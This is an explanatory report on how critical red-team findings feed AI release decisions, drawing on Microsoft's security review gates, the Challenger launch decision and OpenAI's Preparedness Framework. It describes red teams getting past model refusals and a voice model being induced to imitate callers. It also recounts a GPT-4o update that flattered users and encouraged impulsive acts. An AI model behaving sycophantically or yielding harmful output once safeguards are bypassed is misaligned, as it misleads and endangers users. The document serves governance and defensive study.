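# How critical red-team findings reach AI release decisions

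## From a red-team finding to a release decision

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails. Military planners first used it, simulating an enemy's tactics to test their own plans, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, now red-team their models before release. The red team tries to draw harmful behaviour out of a model or to get past its safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or scale of harm, such as training the model to refuse, filters, and limits on who gets access. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, notes in *Red teaming for gen AI harms* that people can do this with or without automated tools, once or at several points in a model's life.

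A red-team finding records that a specific input to a specific version of the model led to a specific bad result. Engineers can handle many findings as part of their normal work. A few are critical, meaning they are serious enough that the release should not go ahead unchanged unless someone senior agrees. A critical finding has to get from the tester who made it to someone with the power to hold the launch, and several other people handle it along the way.

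One bad result could hold up the release of a model that did well on thousands of other tests, partly because of scale. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That is 1,500 people in every million, so a fault that appears only in such conversations still reaches many people. A good average score also offers little reassurance, because it measures how the model usually behaves, while a successful attack proves that the model can behave harmfully and that others could find or copy the attack. If the fault comes from training, developers also cannot fix it by changing a line of code.

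Late testing makes findings more expensive to act on. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. Red teaming often started only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before public release. A finding about the basic design then meant costly rework, which managers resisted. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise the boss was hinting that the defenders ought to win. The study can't show how common such pressure is, because the sample is small and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience.

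*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found problematic behaviour in every case it covered but no decision to withhold a model. The review probably overstates somewhat how often models are released after such findings, since developers have little reason to publish tests of models they don't release.

### The steps in order

Companies use different names for these steps and often merge them. Some of the testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed planned the attack, ran it, wrote the report and proposed the fix themselves. Laid out in full, the chain looks like this:

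1. Finding. A tester gets the model to do something harmful and saves the input, the output, the model version and the settings.
2. Reproduction. Somebody else tries to get the same result. Generative models can answer the same input differently each time, so this person needs to learn how often the fault occurs and what sets it off.
3. Severity rating. Testers and safety staff judge how bad the harm would be, how many people it could reach and how easily someone could cause it deliberately.
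4. Named owner. One person takes responsibility for getting the finding settled. Without an owner, a report can sit in a database until launch day.
5. Fix or safeguard. The owner's team retrains the model so that the behaviour goes away, or leaves the model alone and puts something around it, such as a filter.
6. Retest. The red team attacks again, with the old method and with variations on it. If the attack still works, the finding goes back to its owner.
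7. Review body. A group reads the evidence and recommends what to do. Some companies also bind themselves with stop-ship criteria, conditions written in advance that block a release while they hold.
8. Go/no-go decision. An executive or a committee decides whether the product ships, and in what form.

At any point, someone who can't settle a finding may escalate it to someone with more authority. This often happens when two people disagree about the severity rating.

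### Severity, repair, authority and notice

In a launch meeting, "it's fixed" can easily become "it was never that serious", and "the board knows" can become "the board approved it", so each statement needs its own evidence.

Severity is a judgement about harm, and people differ over it in good faith. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews, raises the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour. Even trained clinicians disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians rating its models' responses in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

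A retest checks whether a finding has been fixed, but the result depends on whether the red team attacks the model alone or the finished product with its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a public report on the models' tests and safeguards, describes red-teaming these voice models without the product's outer safeguards, first before any safety training and then in two more rounds as the training improved. OpenAI used the early findings to decide to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and used the later rounds to check the repairs. A failure in such a test may never reach a user, because a filter in the finished product would catch it. A filter can also make a product look repaired while the fault stays in the model. Outsiders often can't tell which situation applies. In the cases that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* covered, developers frequently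 left out the specifics of what they had done.

Authority comes from written rules and job titles, and testers seldom have it, however alarming their results. When one team in the study by Ren and colleagues broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors, the leadership ordered the attacks to stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate makes the release decision for the gravest risks, on the recommendation of an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group.

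Directors, regulators and the public may be entitled to information about a risk without having the power to stop the release. The law now requires some of this disclosure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) sets out how the company's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

### What the decision can be

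The company's options range from releasing the product as planned to cancelling it. Releasing as planned makes sense if the finding turned out to be minor or the retest was clean. Otherwise, the company can add safeguards before release or delay to allow time for a proper fix. It can also stage the rollout, giving the product first to a small or vetted group and deciding on wider access based on what it learns from them. Another option is to remove the feature that causes the problem and release the rest. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) records that the company instructed the model not to sing in the limited first release of a voice mode, as a precaution over copyright.

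These choices can be combined, and most of them leave some residual risk, which remains even with the safeguards in place and which someone has to accept. A review body can also favour options in the middle of the range. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend different conditions of release, and OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

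### Catastrophic risks and ordinary product harms

Several large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which commit them to test for certain extreme dangers and to hold back a model until its safeguards are good enough. These frameworks deliberately cover a narrow set of risks. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, new and severe, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

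In those areas, the route from a finding to a release decision is fairly clear. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, and that this called for stronger safeguards.

A chatbot that handles a suicidal user badly or encourages a lonely one to depend on it falls outside the framework areas, as does a voice model that impersonates someone, because the harm, though it may be terrible, affects one person at a time. Findings like these usually go through ordinary product review, where the company also weighs helpfulness, tone and user satisfaction. For the GPT-Live launch, the red team tested for impersonation, self-harm and emotional reliance, among other things, but the determination that OpenAI reports from the Safety Advisory Group concerned only the three framework areas.

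Ordinary review can be strict, but it has often had fewer written rules. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, showed the consequences in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why review did not stop it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automated scores were good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

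OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Concerns that were once only mentioned in a launch meeting can therefore become grounds for stopping a launch, though in this case the change came after users had been harmed.

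### An invented example

The company, people and numbers in this example are invented, but OpenAI observed rare instances of the same fault while testing GPT-4o.

A company is nine days from launching a voice assistant and expects a million calls a day. A tester reviewing recordings of 1,000 test calls finds three in which the assistant finishes a sentence in the caller's own voice. The tester has the three audio clips and a hunch that interruptions are involved, and can file a report and suggest a rating but cannot hold the launch.

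The next day an engineer replays each of the three calls a hundred times and gets the borrowed voice in 11 of the 300 replays. Nearly all of the 11 happen when the caller interrupts over background noise, so the fault has a trigger. Its frequency is less certain. Three events in 1,000 calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.06% to 0.87% (a 95% confidence interval). At full scale the best guess is 3,000 calls a day, but it could be anywhere from 600 to 8,700. The engineer confirms the report rather than closing it as a fluke.

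Seven days before launch, the product manager and the safety lead meet to rate the finding and disagree about how serious it is. The product manager emphasizes that 997 calls went well and only three callers heard something strange. The safety lead is worried that the model can copy a stranger's voice from a few seconds of speech, and wonders whether a fraudster could make it do so on demand. They ask the red team to try, and it succeeds in 12 of 200 attempts. They rate the finding critical, which means that neither of them can approve the launch alone. They make the head of voice engineering the finding's owner and warn the executive in charge that a decision is coming.

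The owner can assign engineers and choose the remedy. Retraining might remove the cause, but it would take three weeks, and the company would have to repeat its other safety tests on the new model. A filter that compares the outgoing voice with the approved one, and ends the call if they differ, would take three days. The owner chooses the filter but can't close the finding until the red team has tested it.

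Three days before the planned release, the red team starts the retest. It runs 30,000 automated calls because another 1,000 would be too few. At a true imitation rate of 0.3%, 1,000 calls would include no imitation about 5% of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000), and a useless filter would then pass. In the 30,000 calls, the model imitates the caller's voice 91 times. The filter stops 89 of these and misses two, and it wrongly cuts off another 30 calls. The deliberate attack now fails in all 200 attempts, though a true success rate of up to about 1.5% would still fit that result. Almost all the calls are in English.

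The company's framework for catastrophic risks has its own panel, but voice imitation is outside that panel's remit, so a five-person product safety group reviews the case two days before launch. The group reads a short memo with the clips, the test results and the gap in languages. It can ask for more tests or recommend an outcome. Four members recommend an English-only release to 5% of users. The fifth wants to wait for a retrained model and objects in writing.

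On the last day the executive has the recommendation, the objection and these options:

| Decision | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Release as planned | About 3,000 imitations a day |
| Release to everyone with the filter | About 67 imitations a day, and 1,000 good calls cut off |
| Staged rollout, English only, 5% of users | About 3 imitations a day, and 50 good calls cut off |
| Delay for retraining | At least three weeks lost, with no guarantee that retraining works |
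| Remove the ability to interrupt | Main trigger gone, but a stiffer product and another round of tests |
| Cancel | No imitations and no product |

The executive picks the staged rollout and signs a page that states the remaining risk and requires tests in five more languages before anyone widens access. The page also lets the head of voice engineering switch off the assistant, without asking anyone, on any day with more than ten confirmed imitations. The company informs the board's safety committee and the customer support staff, describes the fault in its system card, and tells the tester the outcome.

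## Release gates and stop-ship criteria in engineering

The company in the invented example had no written rule about how much voice imitation was too much, so two managers had to argue about it seven days before launch. Software and aerospace engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. They usually responded by deciding early what would stop a release and who had to approve it.

A release gate is a point in development that a product may pass only after a named person or body approves. A stop-ship criterion is a written condition that can block that approval. For an online service, the criterion might be that an outsider can take control of the server, and a named security manager would have to confirm at the gate that this is not possible.

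Checklists, targets and review meetings can look like release gates or stop-ship criteria without stopping anything. A checklist records that people carried out certain tasks, and a team can complete it while a serious fault remains. A target is a level the team hopes to reach, but a product that misses it can still ship. A review meeting is a gate only if someone there can refuse approval and the refusal keeps the product from moving forward.

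Whether a stop-ship criterion binds depends on how the organisation sets it up. The limit has to be written before the result is known, because people who write it afterwards tend to choose one that the result meets. It should be measurable, so that two people with the same evidence agree on whether it has been met. The person responsible for it shouldn't also be responsible for the schedule, because they would have to choose between two parts of their job. Anyone who waives it should have to record their name and reason where more senior people will see them.

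### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft has required its developers to follow a process called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) since 2004. *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2010) describes how each project team negotiates minimum security standards at the start of a project, and how a security advisor from outside the team then approves or tightens them. The advisor must be free to report that the team has fallen short. One of the standards, the bug bar, sets which severities of security flaw block the release. A team might commit, for example, to ship with no known flaw rated "critical" or "important". Microsoft advises never relaxing the bar once it is set, partly because developers would lose track of a bar that moved.

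The bar only works if people can't argue a flaw's rating down. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, describes an earlier Microsoft system that failed on this point. Staff scored each flaw from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, ease of attack, number of users affected and ease of discovery, then averaged the scores. Whether Microsoft fixed a flaw before release could depend on who had found it first. For example, Sullivan imagines a developer and a tester scoring the same flaw, which lets an attacker read and alter a database. The developer thinks the attack takes expertise and the vulnerable page is hard to find, and arrives at 3.8. The tester, who knows that free tools automate the attack and that anyone could guess the page's address, arrives at 10. Their damage scores are 5 and 10, although they give the same reason for them.

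With the bug bar, staff answer questions that are more factual, then look up the rating. They record what kind of harm the flaw allows, whether it affects a user's computer or a server, and who could exploit it. In the sample bar that Sullivan reproduces, a flaw that lets an anonymous stranger run code on a server is rated critical. If the attacker has to log in first, it is rated important instead. The tracking software fills in the rating, and the team can set the flaw's priority above that rating but not below it. The rating doesn't depend on how many days remain before launch, since an attacker can exploit a flaw regardless of when the team found it.

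Microsoft's documents differ on which flaws must be fixed before release. Sullivan reports that internal teams had to fix everything rated above "low", while *Phase 5*, Microsoft's guide to the release stage, rules out known flaws at any of the four ratings, including low. Microsoft cautions that the guide doesn't describe exactly how it secures every product.

### The Final Security Review

The bug bar takes effect at a gate called the Final Security Review, where the security advisor examines the project's threat models, security tool output, deferred flaws and requests for exceptions. The review can't start until the team has finished the earlier security reviews, and Microsoft recommends holding it four to six weeks before release. That leaves some time for repairs, which the testers in the study by Ren and colleagues often didn't have.

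The review can end in three ways:

- Pass. The team has corrected every problem that the review found.
- Pass with exceptions. The advisor and the team have agreed on how to handle requirements that the team couldn't meet. They log what remains and the team corrects it in the next release.
- Escalation. The advisor and the team can't agree, so the advisor can't approve the project and the company can't release it. The team either meets the requirements or asks higher management to decide.

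For an escalation, the advisor and the team write a single report that describes the risk and the reasons for wanting to ship anyway. The report normally goes to the executive who runs the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A team that skips the procedure, for example by claiming a pass it didn't get, fails immediately, and the project's executives and the security executive are notified.

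The project team cannot relax the release bar, but executives can still ship a product that falls short of it. Unlike lowering the bar, granting an exception leaves the flaw's rating unchanged and requires someone senior to read about it. Microsoft's current guidance, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, adds an expiry date. Each exception also needs a reason and a repair plan, and the seniority of the approver depends on the risk. If the exception expires before the repair is done, the team has to ask again.

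### Flight readiness reviews and launch commit criteria

NASA's space shuttle programme had a longer series of gates, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described in 1986. Contractors (Level IV) certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA project managers at the field centres (Level III) reviewed the certificates and sent their own endorsement to the programme manager in Houston (Level II). About two weeks before launch, NASA's head of space flight chaired the final Flight Readiness Review (Level I). A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch and held the last scheduled review one day before launch.

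Launch commit criteria are the written conditions for going ahead on launch day, including the weather and the state of the vehicle. Some were firm limits and others were advisory. For instance, managers had to discuss bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the used boosters, but they did not have to stop the launch. NASA could also place a "launch constraint" on a known fault, which required managers to resolve it, or justify flying with it, before the next launch.

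### The Challenger launch decision

Challenger passed all these gates and broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The commission found that the cause was a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed and let hot gas through. Each joint had a rubber O-ring to hold in the gas and a second one behind it as a backup, but NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup in 1982.

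After an April 1985 flight, inspectors found a joint in which the first ring had never sealed and gas had begun to erode the second. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on the problem, which was a kind of stop-ship criterion. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but the commission found that neither Level II nor Level I knew about this one. Staff had also mistakenly marked the problem as closed, and Mulloy gave this as the reason it didn't come up in Challenger's readiness review.

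On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to the low 20s Fahrenheit overnight. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared the effect to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. In flight, the rubber O-rings had less than a second to seal. In 1985 Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart, as happens in the joint at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

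Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall on a conference call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the Level II programme manager. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to escalate.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C). That was their temperature on the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, when black soot got past the first ring. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

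The NASA managers on the line disagreed. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when the managers asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. At some point that evening, Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He didn't think the people in Utah heard him.

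The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The managers compared temperatures only for flights on which the O-rings had been damaged. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had some damage, compared with all four of the flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose the dividing line with hindsight, so that figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence. The existing flight records were enough to show the pattern, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis.

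At about 10:30 p.m., Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager in the room, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Kilminster went back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. Thiokol now argued that the data were inconclusive, that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first didn't. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

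Lund told the commission he hadn't noticed that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night its engineers were trying to prove that the booster would fail and couldn't do so.

Half an hour later, Mulloy phoned Aldrich to report that high seas were driving the recovery ships away from where the boosters would come down. An advisory launch criterion required the call because the parachutes might be lost. Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings. He later testified that they were a Level III matter the project had resolved, that no criterion had been violated, and that no waiver was needed. The next morning an ice crew measured about 8°F near the base of the right-hand booster and didn't report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature. NASA also had no limit for the temperature of the joint.

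The head of space flight, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, the launch director and Aldrich all told the commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that NASA wouldn't have launched if they had known. This is believable because Hardy had said during the call that he wouldn't overrule the contractor, though such claims are easier to make after a disaster.

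Managers can also fail to recognize an objection made to them directly. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad and told the management team that it couldn't assure a safe flight. The president of Rockwell's Space Transportation Systems Division thought this meant no, but Arnold Aldrich, NASA's shuttle program manager, took it as a reservation. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. The ice turned out not to have caused the accident.

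### Normalization of deviance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decision was a mistake, not misconduct, although many people thought managers had broken safety rules under pressure. Vaughan had also expected to find misconduct, but she recalls in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that the apparent violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules".

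Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises as a gradual process in which people come to redefine something anomalous as normal. The O-ring records collected by the commission show this process. The designers expected no erosion. When erosion appeared, engineers calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches and showed in a test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so erosion became acceptable within that limit. Then a ring on the April 1985 flight lost 0.171 inches. NASA blamed how technicians had checked that joint for leaks, changed the check and kept flying.

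Warnings also got shorter as they moved up through the reviews. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperature made gas more likely to get past a ring. It added that the next flight could behave the same way, and called this acceptable. The later briefing at Level I was one page long and didn't mention temperature.

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) argues that an organisation's history and culture shape what its members consider rational. Penalties then do little good, because nobody thinks they are doing anything wrong. Vaughan rejects the explanation that managers are "amoral calculators" who knowingly break rules because they judge the benefit to be worth the risk. She doesn't deny that there was pressure. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production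 pressure among the causes of normalization, along with poor communication and workplace culture.

Vaughan's account seems right about the years before the launch, when managers openly discussed and signed off each step. It explains less about the evening before, when Thiokol's managers abandoned a recommendation within half an hour of hearing their customer's reaction. At least one rule was also broken, since the launch constraint never went to Level II. The commission also noticed the gradual acceptance, and quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the decisions to Russian roulette because each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next.

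The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is pressure, it helps to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. But an independent reviewer can still get used to a fault after enough safe flights. A better defence against normalization is to write down what the current safety argument predicts and agree that the argument lapses if a result exceeds the prediction. Under that rule, the 0.171-inch erosion would have grounded the shuttle until someone produced a new argument.

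### What carries over to language models

Much of this applies to AI with little change, and Microsoft's guidance already points developers to a version of the bug bar for AI and machine learning. A developer can rate a finding by its effects, appoint an outside advisor and put an expiry date on each exception. It is harder to write a criterion for a system that fails only some of the time.

An engineer who finds a conventional security flaw can normally trigger it again, but a language model may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. Whether a model meets a release criterion of "no known critical failures" therefore depends heavily on how many times testers tried each request.

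Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is 0.00994, so the test rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. The last column of this table shows what the limit would mean if users made a million similar requests a day.

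| Attempts, none successful | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Harmful answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If the red team got one harmful answer in 300 attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 1.0% to about 1.6%, yet under a rule of "no known failures" that one answer would decide whether the model shipped. The rule also gives a company a reason to test less, because less testing is likely to find fewer failures.

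A stronger criterion states the highest acceptable failure rate and the amount of testing needed to show that the model is below it. Microsoft has long had a similar requirement for fuzzing, in which a program feeds damaged files to software to see whether it breaks. Certain file-reading code must go through at least 500,000 such attempts, including at least 250,000 since the last bug serious enough to meet Microsoft's bug bar. A team therefore can't pass just because it tested too little to find bugs.

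For a language model, even a large number of attempts covers only the kinds of attack the red team tried. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what users will do later. Three hundred rewordings of one trick may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. A chatbot also accepts any text in any language over a long conversation, whereas a file reader takes files of a known format. Attackers choose their methods and can keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The criterion should therefore also set requirements for the search, such as which methods and languages the red team must cover and how many hours skilled people must spend looking for new attacks.

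Test results for a model may no longer hold after it is retrained. A programmer who repairs a conventional flaw changes known lines of code and can concentrate the retest there, but another round of training can alter a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the repair. The safe rule is to apply test results only to the version tested and to repeat the tests on the next one. Rerunning automated attacks is cheap, but bringing back human experts is expensive, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to argue that the new model is close enough to the old one. NASA's managers made a similar argument when they called each new case of O-ring erosion consistent with earlier flights.

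People can use measurable criteria to dismiss a worry that nobody has measured yet. Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness", much as OpenAI's expert testers could say only that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. Thiokol's engineers didn't know how likely the joint was to fail below 53°F, so they reasonably proposed staying within the temperature range where it had already flown. A developer can set the same kind of limit for a model by holding back any language or feature until the red team has tested it.

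## Advice, decision and reversal at OpenAI

Thiokol's engineers could advise against launching Challenger, but only others could call off the launch. Power over an AI release can be split in the same way. Those who advise can recommend an outcome, but others may reject it. Those who decide determine whether the release goes ahead. Those with the power to reverse can overturn that decision if they learn of it in time.

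Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, assigns advice, decision and reversal to different people. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from across the company, gives advice. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The chief executive or delegate could therefore approve a release even if a red-team finding convinced every member of the SAG to advise against it.

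### From test results to a recommendation

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that are much more capable than earlier ones, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff will use. Some changes to existing models are covered too, such as publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that people need to run it themselves. If it isn't clear whether the framework applies, the SAG makes the final decision.

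Testers first run automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of it after defeating the refusals. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.

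The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence from a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways the release could lead to severe harm and match each one to the planned protections. They also give evidence of how well the protections work, estimate the remaining risk and note any important limits in the information. OpenAI suggests measuring, among other things, how often a red team succeeds relative to the resources it uses, since getting past a filter in an hour is much more worrying than getting past it after a month of expert work.

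Suppose a model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and a red team finds a prompt that gets past its refusals. The model's ability belongs in the Capabilities Report and the prompt in the Safeguards Report, because the prompt undermines the claim that malicious users can't use the ability. OpenAI could retrain the model, show that its monitoring would catch such users before they did much harm, or limit access to people it trusts.

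After reading both reports, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. If evidence later emerges that a safeguard isn't working, OpenAI promises to check that evidence and review the safeguards again.

The SAG depends heavily on the people who write these reports. A red-team finding could be weakened as it is passed up to the SAG, as the O-ring warnings were at NASA. Requiring staff to state the limits of their information should help, and the SAG can ask outside experts for a second opinion. But OpenAI's framework doesn't give the red team the right to present its findings directly to the SAG.

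### High and Critical thresholds

The framework sets two thresholds for each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The main duties at High apply before release, but at Critical OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

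The duties at High differ by area:

| Area | What counts as High | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help for a person with basic training to create a known threat | Strong security for the model, and protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | The same, plus protection against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
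| AI self-improvement | An effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security for the model |

The self-improvement row is the weakest as a release gate, since it lists security controls but no safeguards that depend on release.

The Critical rule, which is the same in all three areas, requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it hadn't specified any. The framework's appendix gives examples of protections for High models only, so the rule committed OpenAI to stopping development and then working out a standard.

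A threshold's usefulness also depends on how the company handles doubtful cases. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example from August 2026, when the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model and tightened security without waiting for proof.

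This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. However, the precaution applies to a model's capabilities. The framework is less definite about the separate question of whether the model's safeguards are good enough.

### How much power the SAG has

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If members disagree about a finding, leadership's appointee can therefore decide what the SAG recommends.

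Short terms bring in new members, who may question a fault that their predecessors had got used to. OpenAI says it wants fresh perspectives, with some reappointments for continuity. But short terms also make it easy for leadership to replace an awkward member the following year without having to dismiss anyone.

The framework also lets leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by prolonging the debate. The rule is reasonable, since a panel that could hold up a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto that nobody had openly given it. But the wording is broader than necessary to prevent this, because OpenAI could have set a deadline for the SAG's advice and required leadership to wait until then.

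OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and under the company's framework it can also go ahead without hearing from the group. Microsoft's executives could overrule a security advisor too, but only after receiving a written report.

For urgent risks, staff can request a fast track, in which the SAG processes a report quickly and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, gives a hypothetical example in which staff discover a better way of prompting a model and now expect the next one to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. They request a fast track. The SAG and the chief executive agree with the evidence, and development of the next model can't continue until safeguards are in place. The fast track gets advice to leadership sooner, but it doesn't let the SAG halt anything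 while leadership decides.

The SAG has some influence beyond giving advice. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, so it helps determine what testers look for. OpenAI also promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore risk colleagues finding out.

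The public would have less information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for its decision, but it doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. It has sometimes reported the group's conclusions anyway, as it did for GPT-Live.

### What changed after 2023

Version 2 kept the division of powers from the December 2023 beta, in which the SAG gave advice, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The beta also had the clause about filibustering. Version 2 made larger changes to what the board received and what a model had to achieve before release.

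Under the beta, a dedicated Preparedness team wrote a monthly report for the SAG, leadership and the board. When the SAG's chair passed a case to leadership, the board received it too. OpenAI specified that directors would get appropriate documents without having to ask. It also planned to consult the board on appointments to the SAG.

Version 2 leaves out the monthly report, the automatic copies and the consultation. The board's safety committee still has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but a director has to suspect a problem before asking about it. The 2023 arrangement was better in this respect, at least on paper, because a worrying result would have reached the directors even if leadership didn't think it worth mentioning.

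Under the beta, staff also scored each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in each area. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and it couldn't further develop a model that still scored critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had since dropped this limit and would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even critical-risk models if a rival had already released a similar one.

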